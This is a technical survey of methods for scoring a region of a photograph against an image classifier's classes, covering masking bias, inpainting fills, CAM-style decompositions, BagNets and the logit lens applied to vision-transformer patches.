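To mask a segment, many programs fill it with its own average colour. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) points out that this barely changes a segment of nearly uniform colour and leaves its edges visible, often clearly enough for the classifier to recognise the object. A hand filled this way becomes a flat, skin-coloured silhouette. Filling every segment with the same fixed colour avoids this, but relies on that colour not favouring any class.

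Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) showed in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that this assumption can fail badly. They removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tracked the predictions of a ResNet-50. As they blacked out more patches, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. Once a quarter of the image was gone, the predictions had mostly lost any connection with the original class. A pattern of black squares looks like a crossword, so the network was responding to the mask, an effect Jain and colleagues call missingness bias.

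Filling the masked areas with the dataset's average colour, random colours or random noise gave similar results. Blurring them reduced the bias but did not remove it, and the team could still roughly make out what completely blurred photographs showed. Masking SLIC segments also caused the bias, while very large patches caused less. One solid patch over a hand therefore probably causes less bias than the scattered squares in the main experiment. Keeping the hand in place and filling in everything else avoids enlargement but exposes the result to much more of this bias.

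The bias can also determine which regions seem important. LIME, a widely used saliency method, covers random sets of segments and fits a linear formula that predicts a class's output from which segments are visible. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight fill colours. For the ResNet-50, the most important regions found with different colours agreed barely more than randomly chosen regions would.

Vision transformers can avoid the problem because they can work with fewer patches than usual. Jain and colleagues deleted the unwanted patches before the first attention layer, and the remaining patches kept their position encodings. Even with large parts of the image missing, a transformer called ViT-S mostly kept its original prediction or changed to a related class, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm. Blacking out pixels also harmed this transformer's predictions less than the ResNet's, but deleting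 patches worked better. In photographs of people with other objects, deleting the people changed the transformer's predictions for those objects less than blacking out the people changed the ResNet's.

To remove a hand, one would delete every patch it touches, which also removes a little of the surroundings. One could also keep only those patches, and so score the hand without enlarging it or filling anything in. But that would leave perhaps a dozen of the 196 patches, so the input would again be very different from a training photograph.

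Training a convolutional network on photographs with half the patches blacked out largely removed the bias, but the new network may respond to hands differently from the original.

### Measuring the bias and correcting for it

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the usual measure of the bias. It compares how often the network predicts each class before and after masking. If p(c) is the share of intact photographs that the network assigns to class c, and q(c) the share of masked ones, then

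bias = q(1) × log[q(1) / p(1)] + q(2) × log[q(2) / p(2)] + … + q(1000) × log[q(1000) / p(1000)]

The sum is zero if masking leaves the shares unchanged. If "crossword puzzle" rises from 0.1 to 5 percent of the predictions, its term is 0.05 × log(50), or about 0.2. Anyone who plans to mask hands can first place hand-sized masks at random on ordinary photographs and see which classes are predicted more or less often.

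Sridhar and colleagues also propose a correction that leaves the network unchanged and passes its class scores z through one more linear layer, Wz + b. They fit W and b so that the corrected prediction for a masked image matches the network's prediction for the intact one. On medical data, including brain scans and chest X-rays, this often did as well as retraining or redesigning the network. It is less suitable for finding which classes the network associates with a hand. With 1,000 classes, W has a million entries and mixes every class score with all the others. Because W and b are fitted to restore the original prediction, the correction may also cancel some of the real effect of removing the hand.

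### Realistic fills

Another remedy is to replace the region with something plausible. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes Prediction Difference Analysis, which subtracts the classifier's average result over many contents that would plausibly fit the rest of the photograph, rather than its result for one grey patch. This requires a model of what usually appears there. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, replaced LIME's grey fill with the output of an inpainting network, which fills a gap to match its surroundings.

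Recent work uses better inpainting models. Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to replace or remove objects in drone photographs. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, chose a faster network called LaMa because LIME typically needs 1,000 altered copies of each photograph. In their test on a picture of a Band Aid, LIME ranked the Band Aid as the most important segment with LaMa, but not with any of the eight solid-colour fills they had tried first.

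LaMa's fills were also much closer to real photographs. On a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images, they scored 6.7, compared with 30.5 for average colours and 56.5 for an older inpainting network. Inpainting is therefore not always more realistic than a flat patch. The explanations made with LaMa scored somewhat better than ordinary LIME's on a test with 100 photographs, but they took almost three times as long to produce and varied slightly more from run to run.

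An inpainting network can also repaint the object that the mask removed. In a photograph of rose hips, LaMa used the few red pixels left at the edge of the mask to paint new rose hips, and the classifier remained confident. Widening the mask by eight pixels solved this. Hands are probably harder to remove, because the network is likely to add a hand to a wrist that ends at the mask. If the fill contains another hand, a mask score near zero doesn't show whether the original hand affected the prediction, so somebody has to look at the fills.

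*Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), a study of programs that describe pictures, identifies two further risks: the effect of filling a region may come from what the inpainting model tends to paint, and the model may alter parts of the picture outside the mask. The main result held when the team repeated its experiment with a second, quite different inpainting model.

### Confidence without a recognisable object

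Even without a misleading fill, a confident prediction may not come from the hand. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the smallest set of pixels that keeps a classifier confident. Their program replaces pixels with a neutral value in batches, starting with those that seem to matter least, and stops before the confidence falls below a threshold. An Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet stayed at least 90 percent confident with only 9 percent of the pixels on average. These pixels were often near the borders of the photograph. For "pizza" they were mostly on the rim of the plate and the table, and for "traffic light" they were mostly in the sky.

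People can recognise little from the few pixels that masking leaves. Four participants chose the right class 19 percent of the time when they saw only 5 percent of the pixels in small images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Networks trained on the full images were right more than 90 percent of the time.

Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation and argue that the pixels contain real statistical patterns. An Inception v3 trained only on images reduced in this way to 10 percent of their pixels reached 71.4 percent accuracy on new photographs reduced the same way. However, a network had picked these pixels to support its own prediction, so their arrangement may itself have revealed the class.

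Carter and colleagues searched for pixels that would preserve the prediction, which explains why their results seem to conflict with those of Jain and colleagues, whose network could no longer identify the object when a quarter of the image was missing. The pixels they found were also specific to one network. A CIFAR-10 network classified 94.8 percent of the remnants selected using it correctly, but a second network of the same design, trained from a different random start, classified only 25.8 percent of them correctly.

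A classifier may therefore label a crop "mitten" with high confidence because of a strip of background in one corner. This can be checked easily by shifting the box a few pixels or repeating the test with a separately trained network. Carter and colleagues found that averaging several networks increased the number of pixels needed for a confident prediction, so an averaged prediction is less likely to depend on a small fragment of the image.

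### Searching for the best region

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, searched for whole regions instead of single pixels. An extremal perturbation is the mask of a given area that most raises a chosen class score when the photograph stays sharp inside the mask and becomes blurred outside it:

best mask for area a = the smooth mask of area a with the highest S(c)

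The program adjusts the mask step by step, following the gradient of the score, and repeats the search for areas from 5 to 80 percent of the photograph. It then selects the smallest area that matches the score of the full photograph. For a picture of a porcupine, a region of about 15 percent scored higher than the full photograph, and blurring a region of about 20 percent lowered the score roughly as far as blurring everything. The porcupine's region was thus both sufficient and necessary for a high score, so the tests of keeping and removing it agreed. These tests are unlikely to give such clear results for a hand in a photograph of a fish.

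The smoothness rule was added because earlier, less constrained searches tended to find odd patterns that exploit quirks of the network. The rule also helps explain why these regions usually cover recognisable objects while Carter's pixels do not, so a tidy region is partly a product of the search. Carter and colleagues object to methods that favour sensible-looking results, because a network may depend on patterns that make no sense to people.

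Like XRAI, the search starts from a class, but it can still test a crop's result in reverse. If the classifier labels a crop of a hand "mitten", we can search for "mitten" in photographs that contain no mittens and count how often the returned region is on a hand. The search always returns some region, so we need to compare that count with how much of each photograph the hands cover.

### Settings to fix and variations to try

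Many choices can change the top classes, so it is best to write down one main version of the procedure, and the variations that will test it, before looking at any results.

| Setting | Main version | Variations |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Outline drawn by someone who has not read the class names | Box shifted by a few pixels; box 25 and 50 percent wider |
| Crop | Cut from the original file; hands under 8 percent of the photograph reported separately | Square box instead of a stretched one |
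| Mask in a convolutional network | Average colour of the dataset, with edges that fade out | Black, blur, two inpainting models with a widened mask |
| Mask in a transformer | Deleted patches | Average colour |
| Comparison | Same mask over a part of the photograph without a hand | Several such places |
| Network | One named set of weights | Another training run; another architecture |

Fading the edges, as Pihlgren and Främling did, avoids a sharp outline that the network could respond to. The comparison mask shows how much the fill alone changes each class score.

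Five boxes, four fills and two networks require 52 classifier runs for each hand, which takes little computing: 10 on crops, 40 on masked photographs and 2 on the intact photograph. The plan should also state in advance how consistently a class must rank high to count, for example in the top five for at least four of the five boxes on both networks. Crops and masks need separate counts, since a class can rank high with one method and low with the other without either result being wrong.

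## Scoring a region from the network's internal activations

Cropping and masking both change the photograph. Anyone with access to the network's internals can instead leave it unchanged and calculate class scores from the activation vectors at the hand's position. In many convolutional networks, this calculation is exact at the last layer. For earlier layers and for vision transformers, it is an estimate whose quality varies between networks.

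### The exact case

GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and many other convolutional networks average the last feature map, the grid of activation vectors from the last convolutional layer, before the class head applies its weights. Applying the weights first and averaging afterwards gives the same result, so the head also implies a score for every single position:

position score(c) = w(c) · h(x,y)

S(c) = average of the position scores for c over all positions + b(c)

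Here h(x,y) is the activation vector at one position, and w(c) is the list of weights for class c. The dot again means multiply the matching entries and add up the results. The constant b(c) is the same for every photograph. A region's score is the average of the scores at its positions.

This example uses an invented last layer with four positions and two channels, and three classes whose constants are zero. The column headings give the class weights.

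| Position | Activations | Tench (1, 1) | Hammer (0.8, −0.5) | Band Aid (0.9, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | (3, 0) | 3 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Fish | (1, 2) | 3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| Background | (0, 1) | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Background | (0, 1) | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Whole photograph (average) | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

The hand's top class is "tench", followed by "Band Aid" and "hammer". The hand is one of four positions, so it contributes 3/4 = 0.75 of the photograph's tench score of 2. The fish contributes another 0.75, and the two background positions contribute 0.25 each. These shares always add up to the full score (apart from the constant), whereas the mask scores of separate regions need not. The prediction for the whole photograph is a poor guide to the hand. In the table, "Band Aid" ranks second for the hand but last for the photograph, because the other three positions lower its score.

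The ranking depends on whether the constant b(c) is included. If it were 0.5 for "Band Aid" and zero for the other classes, adding it would put "Band Aid" first for the hand, with a score of 3.2. Including the constant gives the scores the network would assign to a photograph with the hand's activation vector at every position, while omitting it gives only the hand's contribution.

Subtracting the photograph's own scores changes the order too. The hand then scores 2.8 for "Band Aid", 2.1 for "hammer" and only 1 for "tench", because every position in the photograph supports "tench" to some extent. The subtracted scores show which classes the hand supports more than the photograph as a whole does. Both versions are legitimate, but they measure different things, so it is best to choose one before looking at the results.

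The grid is coarse. A ResNet-50 given a 224 by 224 pixel image has 49 positions in its last layer, so a hand that fills 2 percent of the image is about the size of one position and will usually overlap several. Even with each position weighted by the fraction of its cell that the hand covers, the scores will include some of whatever is next to the hand.

The maps that Zhou and colleagues drew for "dome" and "palace" show these position scores for one class at a time. Their method, class activation mapping (CAM), requires the averaging step. Some networks instead connect every position of the last feature map directly to the class scores, with separate weights for each position. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) shows that the class score of such a network still splits exactly into one share per position.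 But the same activation vector can get different scores in the centre of the photograph and in a corner, which makes it harder to compare hands across photographs.

### Estimates from earlier layers

Earlier layers have finer grids and smaller receptive fields, so they might separate the hand from the fish more cleanly. However, their activations pass through several more layers before reaching the class head, and those layers are not linear. The interface in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* relied on an estimate that Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) used again in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*:

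contribution(c) = h(x,y) · (gradient of S(c) with respect to h(x,y))

The estimate assumes that the gradient is constant from zero to the current activation. This is true in the last layer of an averaging network, where the gradient is w(c) divided by the number of positions. In the example, the hand therefore contributes (3, 0) · (0.25, 0.25) = 0.75 to "tench", which is exactly its share.

In earlier layers the gradient can change along the way. Suppose a later channel becomes active only when fingers and scales occur together:

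u = max(0, f + s − 4) and S(tench) = 2 × u

where f is the activation for fingers at the hand and s the activation for scales at the fish. With f = 3 and s = 2, the tench score is 2. The gradient for f is 2, so the estimated contribution of the hand is 3 × 2 = 6, although setting f to zero would lower the score by only 2. In a photograph without the fish, s is zero, u stays at zero and so does the gradient. The same activation at the hand now contributes nothing. A contribution from an earlier layer therefore describes a hand in its surroundings, and the same hand can have different top classes in different photographs.

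The example also illustrates a deeper difficulty, which Olah and colleagues call path-dependence. Starting with neither activation, adding the hand leaves the score unchanged and then adding the fish raises it by 2, so the fish gets credit for the whole rise. In the reverse order, the hand gets the credit. Nothing in the network determines which order is right. Olah and colleagues concede that one might therefore wonder whether attribution is fundamentally flawed, and that no existing method is clearly the right one.

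They defend their use of it partly because the mapping between adjacent layers is essentially linear, so the problem hardly arises there. Over longer distances, they took the consistency of attribution from the higher layers as a sign that path-dependence does not dominate. They also designed the interface so that a better attribution method could replace theirs. The argument about adjacent layers is sound, and it covers the last layer, where the calculation is exact. For the middle layers, the defence relies on the team's experience, without published measurements. A simple check is to set the hand's activation vector to zero, run the remaining layers, and see whether the classes whose scores fall most are the ones the estimate ranked highest.

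GoogLeNet uses max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring activations. The gradient then goes entirely to that activation, which produces noise and checkerboard patterns in the contributions. Both teams instead spread the gradient over the competing activations, so applying the plain formula to the same network may give different top classes at some positions.

### Why labels from early layers are erratic

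Carter, Armstrong and colleagues picked one random position in each of one million ImageNet photographs and estimated how much the activation vector there contributed to each class. They then grouped similar vectors and averaged the contributions within each group. The averages show which classes a kind of activation tends to support across many contexts.

In early layers, the averages were very small and the top classes were fairly arbitrary. The team's explanation is that textures and simple patterns are weak evidence of the class without their surroundings. A skin-coloured texture might raise the score for "Band Aid" in one photograph and lower it in another, so the effects would nearly cancel in the average. When a thousand averages are all close to zero, the top five are whichever happen to be slightly higher. The team found the labels chaotic in places even in a middle layer.

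Later layers give steadier labels but also merge neighbouring things. In the middle layer, sand and water formed separate groups that both supported "sandbar", but in the last layer before the class head, a single activation combined them. A hand and the fish it holds could merge in the same way. No layer is best on both counts, so it makes sense to report the last layer, where the calculation is exact, and add one or two middle layers to check whether the hand's top classes remain with a smaller receptive field.

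### What Grad-CAM changes

Grad-CAM is the most familiar method of this family, and its maps look like the position scores above, but they can differ from them. Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, wanted to extend CAM to networks without the averaging step. They average the gradient over all positions, which gives one weight per channel and class:

weight(c,k) = average over all positions of the gradient of S(c) with respect to channel k

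map(c) at (x,y) = weight(c,1) × h(x,y,1) + weight(c,2) × h(x,y,2) + …

They then set negative values to zero and rescale the map from 0 to 1. For a network that averages its last feature map, the gradient is the same at every position, so averaging it changes nothing. Draelos and Carin prove that CAM, Grad-CAM and the unaveraged product of activation and gradient give identical maps in this case.

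Elsewhere the averaging loses information. If one channel has an activation of 1 at both the hand and the fish, and gradients of −1 at the hand and 3 at the fish, the hand's contribution is −1, so it counts against the class. Grad-CAM uses the average gradient of 1 at both positions, so it shows the hand and the fish supporting the class equally. Draelos and Carin call their unaveraged version HiResCAM. On ordinary photographs, they found that Grad-CAM's highlighted areas were often bigger and rounder than HiResCAM's, which makes them look more like whole objects. Selvaraju and colleagues averaged the gradients because it made the maps less sensitive to gradient noise.

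Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested this weakness directly in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They trained a convolutional network that could not use the lower part of the photograph, and most CAM methods still gave that part positive scores. If the hand had been in that part, the maps would have attributed evidence to a region that had no influence on the output.

Grad-CAM's last two steps also make it unsuitable for ranking classes. Rescaling gives every class a maximum of 1, even when its evidence is negligible, and removing negative values hides the classes that the hand is evidence against. To score a hand with a network that lacks the averaging step, it is better to use the unaveraged products at the last convolutional layer, without rescaling them or removing negative values.

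### A position in the grid is not a region of the photograph

Exact arithmetic at the last layer shows which grid position holds the evidence for a class, but not which pixels the evidence came from. In the worked example, the activation of 3 at the hand might depend a good deal on the fish, because positions in late layers have large receptive fields. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) point out in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* that these fields can extend beyond the edges of the photograph. The area that substantially affects the activation is usually much smaller, but it probably includes a fish held in the hand.

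One useful comparison is a crop of the hand, which contains nothing from outside the box. Another is to edit the fish and leave the hand untouched. If the activation vector at the hand's position changes substantially, some of what looked like evidence from the hand came from the fish or its replacement.

#### Networks that see only small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, designed a network that avoids this problem. They replaced many of the detectors in a ResNet-50 that cover 3 by 3 positions with detectors that cover only one. In the resulting BagNets, each activation vector in the last layer depends only on a square patch of the image, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide depending on the version. A linear layer turns each vector into class scores for its patch, and the network averages these over all patches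 to get the class scores for the whole image.

BagNets with patches 17 pixels wide ranked the correct class among their top five for 80.5 percent of ImageNet photographs, about as often as AlexNet. With patches 33 pixels wide, they did so for 87.6 percent. A 33-pixel patch covers about 2 percent of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, so the network classifies most photographs without relating distant parts to each other. A patch that shows fingers and no fish can count as evidence for "tench", a kind of fish.

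To score a hand with a BagNet, one can average the scores of all patches entirely within its outline. Patches centred near the edge of the hand would include part of the fish. If the hand is too large to fit in any one patch, the top classes are those that match knuckles, fingertips and skin. The exact size of a patch's score may matter little. When Brendel and Bethge replaced every score with 1 or 0, depending on whether it exceeded a threshold, top-5 accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 percent at some thresholds. Classification evidently depends mostly on how many patches support each class.

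A BagNet is a separate network, so its scores for a hand are direct evidence only about BagNets. Brendel and Bethge ran several comparisons to test how similarly ordinary networks work. The class scores of VGG-16, an older convolutional network, correlated with those of the BagNets at 0.70, 0.79 and 0.88 for patches of 9, 17 and 33 pixels. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 percent on the original photographs to 79.4 percent on versions with the local textures kept but the overall layout scrambled.

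A masking test measured how much separate parts of a photograph interact. The test covered spaced-out squares, which together made up a quarter of the image, first one at a time and then all at once. If the parts do not interact, the separate effects add up to the effect of covering all the squares, as they do in a BagNet when the squares are far enough apart. In VGG-16, parts more than 30 pixels apart interacted little. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions.

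BagNets were nevertheless good at finding the pixels that matter to deeper networks. Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 small squares that a heat map rated most important, about 13 percent of the photograph, and recorded the probability the deeper network still gave to the class it had ranked first. A lower probability meant the heat map had found more of what the network relied on.

| Network tested | Heat map from BagNet-17 | Best of four attribution methods run on the tested network |
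|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.151 | 0.162 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.263 | 0.379 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.371 | 0.479 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.326 | 0.423 |

The BagNet found the important squares better than methods with full access to the network under test. This suggests that ordinary networks rely on much the same local evidence, although the deeper ones also combine it over longer distances. If a BagNet and a ResNet-50 return the same top classes for hands, the ResNet's result is less likely to be due to leakage from the fish. If the classes differ, the ResNet may be using context or may have learned something else.

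#### Tracing one activation vector back to its pixels

Kim, Han and Kwak leave the network unchanged and trace which pixels produced a given activation vector in a given photograph. For convolutional networks they work backwards one layer at a time. Each vector v is the sum of what the positions in the layer below passed on to it. The share of a lower position is the part of its contribution that points in the direction of v:

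share = (contribution · v) / (v · v)

Suppose the hand's vector (3, 0) is the sum of (2, 1) from a lower position over the fingers and (1, −1) from another over the fish. The fingers' share of the vector is 6/9 and the fish's is 3/9. The shares of all lower positions add up to 1. Repeating this calculation layer by layer down to the input gives a map of each pixel's share of the vector.

Class maps built from these traces were tested on 752 photographs with outlined objects. For a ResNet-50, the highest point of the map fell on the object in 95.2 percent of cases, hardly more than Grad-CAM's 94.6 percent. On a measure of how much of the map lies within the outline, the traced maps scored 0.579 and Grad-CAM 0.424. These maps combine many vectors for one class, so the scores are only indirect evidence about the trace of a single hand vector. Still, one can use the method to answer the question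 that the exact decomposition leaves open, by adding up the traced contributions inside the outline of the hand and setting aside photographs where they make up, say, less than half of the total.

For vision transformers the team used a different tracing method, because attention can bring in information from anywhere in the image. One feature of a CLIP transformer, which they labelled "despair", was most active on a patch of irrelevant background, and they traced the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the photograph. A vector's position in a transformer can therefore be a poor guide to where in the image its information came from.

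### Applying a transformer's class head to patches

Most vision transformers classify from the class token, so there is no exact share for each patch to calculate. Researchers have borrowed a shortcut from work on language models called the logit lens. It takes a vector from inside the network and passes it directly to the output layer, as though the layers in between did not exist. In an image classifier, this means treating each patch vector as if it were the class token:

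patch score(c) = w(c) · (vector of the patch)

Most implementations normalise the class token just before the class head, and they must then normalise the patch vectors in the same way. The class head can be applied to patch vectors because they have the same length as the class token and pass through the same layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received, so information may stay in a similar form from one layer to the next. Training does not guarantee this, however, because the class head learns only from the class token.

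In *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, Joseph (2024), with Neel Nanda, applied the class head to every patch of a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet. The patches over the cat were labelled "cat" and those over the toilet "toilet", so the labels roughly outlined both objects, although the network had been trained to predict only one label per photograph. Other labels were odd, such as "bagel" for the centre of a green apple and "abaya", a garment, for children in another photograph.

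Joseph also followed the labels through the layers. Just before the ninth block of layers, the cat's patches were labelled as a dog, and "cat" first appeared one block later. Labels from earlier layers were worse than Joseph and a commenter expected. Joseph suggested that different layers may encode the same information along different directions, in which case the class head would mislabel the early ones. These examples come from a few selected photographs, and both the cat and the toilet have ImageNet classes. They show that the method can work on labelled objects, but not how often it works or whether it works for hands.

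### How often a patch returns the photograph's label

In *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) measured how often the top class for a patch in the last layer was the photograph's correct label. They used five validation photographs per class, with outlines of the labelled object. The rate was 60.7 percent for ViT-B/32, whose patches are 32 pixels wide, 67.0 percent for ViT-B/16, which has smaller patches, and 72.6 percent for the deeper ViT-L/16, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing. At least one patch had the correct label in more photographs than the network classified correctly, so some patches encode the correct class even when the network's output is wrong.

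High rates are partly a problem for someone scoring a hand, because they include patches that do not show the labelled object. Vilas and colleagues separated these patches from those that do show it in ViT-B/32. They also removed one of the two kinds from the input and scored the remaining patches.

| Patches scored | Rate with all patches present | Rate after removing the other kind |
|---|---|---|
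| On the labelled object | 71.9% | 44.7% |
| Around it | 56.2% | 38.7% |

More than half of the patches around the object had the object's label as their top class. In a photograph labelled "tench", the hand is part of the surroundings, so "tench" at the hand is close to what we should expect at any patch. Some of this is information leaking from the object through attention, since the rate fell when the object was removed. But 38.7 percent of the surrounding patches still had the missing object's label as their top class, so the network must also have learned which surroundings go with which class.

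The same removal can be used on a single photograph by deleting the fish's patches before the first layer and scoring the hand again. If "tench" disappears from the hand's top classes, it probably came from the fish. If it stays, the hand or the remaining scene supports it independently. Comparing the hand with the other patches around the fish, as in the worked example, also helps by showing which classes rank higher at the hand than elsewhere.

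In another test, Vilas and colleagues blocked the exchange of information between patches in every layer. The rate fell from 60.7 to 0.12 percent, which is about chance level. Blocking only the information from the class token made no difference. The class labels of patches therefore depend on information from other patches, but not on the class token. The drop needs some caution, because a transformer without this exchange receives vectors quite unlike those in training, and any such damage would also lower the rate. Even so, the top classes of a hand patch do not come from that patch's pixels alone.

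One variant in the study was trained without relying on the class token. Much like the convolutional networks above, it averages the patch vectors and applies the head to the average, so each patch has an exact share in the class score, apart from any normalisation after the averaging. This variant had the lowest rate, 52.1 percent. If only the average counts, individual patches need not carry the right label, so a patch's exact share in the score can be a poor description of what the patch shows.

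Reports on this method sometimes use a more generous measure, also from Vilas and colleagues. It gives a patch 1 if the correct class ranks first and 0 if it ranks last, with the score falling steadily in between. This measure can be much higher than accuracy. *Lab Note*, a researcher's web page about information in class tokens, reports results from applying the class head to the class token after the fifth layer of a ViT-B/16. The correct class ranked first in about 10 percent of photographs, but the rank measure was about 95 percent, which corresponds to a rank of around 50 among 1,000 classes. Probes trained for each layer did much better than the class head in the early layers, which supports Joseph's suspicion that the encoding changes from layer to layer.

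### Accurate networks with inverted patch scores

Some networks do not even score the patches on an object higher for its class than the background. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested dozens of transformers on photographs with outlined objects. They measured the share of photographs in which the average patch score for the correct class was higher inside the outline than outside it.

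| Network | Photographs in which the object outscores the background |
|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | 97.5% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2% |
| ViT-B/16 trained with sharpness-aware minimisation | 6.4% |
| DeiT-Ti/16 | 4.1% |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4% |
| CLIP-B/16 | 2.0% |

DeiT is a family of transformers with a different training recipe, and sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that favours solutions where small changes in the weights do little harm. In most ordinary classifiers, the object scores higher than the background, as expected. In the inverted ones, the background almost always scores higher, yet they classify photographs accurately. CLIP, whose "class scores" compare each patch with a caption naming the class, is also inverted. A hand that scores low for a class in DeiT-S might therefore be evidence for that class.

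The inversion is possible because training doesn't directly constrain the patch scores. Suppose the fish provides 4 units of evidence for "tench". A network can store +4 in the fish's patch vector and add it to the class token, or store −4 and subtract it. The class score rises by 4 either way, but applying the class head to the patch gives a positive score in the first case and a negative one in the second. Schaffer and colleagues proved that in a small transformer with one attention layer, different weights can produce exactly the same optimal class scores for every input, while the patch scores are higher on the object, higher on the background, or nearly equal, depending on the weights.

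The proof shows that good classification cannot guarantee meaningful patch scores. It does not predict how a particular network will behave, and the small transformer is much simpler than a real one. In experiments with artificial images, the same team found that the images' properties made one pattern or the other more likely, but training runs on the same data could end in different patterns only because they started from different random weights. Two networks with the same architecture may therefore need separate checks.

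The check, done before scoring any hands, is to run the network on photographs with outlined objects that do have classes and count how often the object scores higher. For most classifiers, Schaffer and colleagues used the second-to-last layer, the last one whose patch vectors can affect the output. Splitting the result by kind of object is also worthwhile, because in one large DINOv2 network the second-to-last layer gave inverted scores for animals and no clear pattern for other things.

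Passing this test is necessary but shows little, because it requires only that the object's average exceed the background's. A network can pass and still return the fish's name for the hand. ViT-B/32 passes in 97.5 percent of photographs, yet Vilas and colleagues found that in such a network, more than half of the surrounding patches had the object's label as their top class.

### Patches that store information about the whole photograph

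Some patch vectors hardly describe their own location. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noticed that a few patch vectors in large transformers are about ten times as long as the rest, where length is the square root of the sum of a vector's squared values. These long vectors made up 2.37 percent of all patches in the largest DINOv2 network. They appeared mostly in uniform background, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

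The team trained linear probes on single patch vectors to find out what they contain.

| Property read from one patch vector | Ordinary patches | Unusually long vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch in the photograph | 41.7% correct | 22.8% correct |
| ImageNet class of the photograph | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Model of car | 10.8% | 85.2% |

The long vectors contain less information about their own position and pixels, and much more about the photograph as a whole. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses patches with little information of their own as storage. A class head applied to such a patch may return the class of the photograph's main object even if the patch shows only empty sky. A hand has more detail than sky, but a plain glove or a bare forearm could contain similarly uniform patches.

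The problem does not affect every transformer. Among DINOv2 networks, only the three largest sizes had these vectors, and they emerged only after a third of the training. DeiT-III, which learned from class labels, had them even at the medium size. In an affected network, the long vectors form a separate group in a histogram of vector lengths. Darcet and colleagues set their cutoff for DINOv2 by hand, at 150, and other networks need other values. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) instead uses the longest 2 percent of each network's vectors. This is easier to apply, but it flags 2 percent of the patches even in a network that has no such group.

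To remedy this, Darcet and colleagues added a few extra vectors, called registers, to the input. Registers belong to no patch, and the network can use them for storage. Networks trained with registers no longer produced the long patch vectors. DeiT-III's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 84.7 percent, and a method that finds objects from patch vectors improved from 11.7 to 27.1 percent on one standard set of photographs.

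Retraining produces a different network, so it doesn't help someone studying an existing one. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the long vectors to a small set of channels and shows how to move those channels' output to an extra vector while the network runs. The results are comparable to those of trained registers. A simpler option is to leave the long vectors out of the hand's average and report how many were omitted.

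Registers may also create a new difficulty. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) warns that the class token can then draw its information from the registers instead of the patches. The patch vectors might no longer share a common encoding with the class token, and the class head could not read them properly. The percentages from Schaffer and colleagues for DINOv2, whose class head uses the class token together with the average patch vector, give mixed evidence on this:

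| Size of DINOv2 | Object outscores background, without registers | With registers |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 96.7% | 97.7% |
| Base | 94.4% | 97.9% |
| Large | 63.5% | 41.1% |
| Giant | 75.6% | 96.8% |

Registers helped in three of the four network sizes, considerably in the largest, but made the fourth worse, so knowing whether a network has registers is no substitute for testing it.

### Better lenses for patches

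The encoding changes between layers, so one remedy is to translate each layer's vectors before applying the class head. The tuned lens, developed for language models, trains a small linear translator for each layer. Joseph recommended trying it on vision transformers. A translator can correct a shift in the encoding, but part of its output for a hand may come from its own training rather than from the classifier.

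*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) uses a version that requires no training. It was made for systems that feed image patches into a language model, and it scores words instead of classes. For each word and layer, it calculates the gradient of the word's final score with respect to the patch vector and averages this gradient over 23 images. A patch's score is its vector multiplied by the average gradient. With class scores, this would be activation times gradient, except that the gradient is averaged over many photographs instead of taken from the one under study. A hand's score would then no longer depend on how the later layers respond to one particular scene, but the hand's vector would still contain whatever attention had already brought in from the fish.

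Another approach doesn't use class names. *Decoding Vision Transformers* argues that the logit lens captures too little of what visual representations contain, and proposes using an image generator to turn the effect of single components into pictures. This is appealing for an object without a class, because a picture can show fingers directly, with no need to infer a hand from "mitten" or "Band Aid". But the pictures also depend on what the generator has learned about how images look, and someone still has to judge whether they show a hand.

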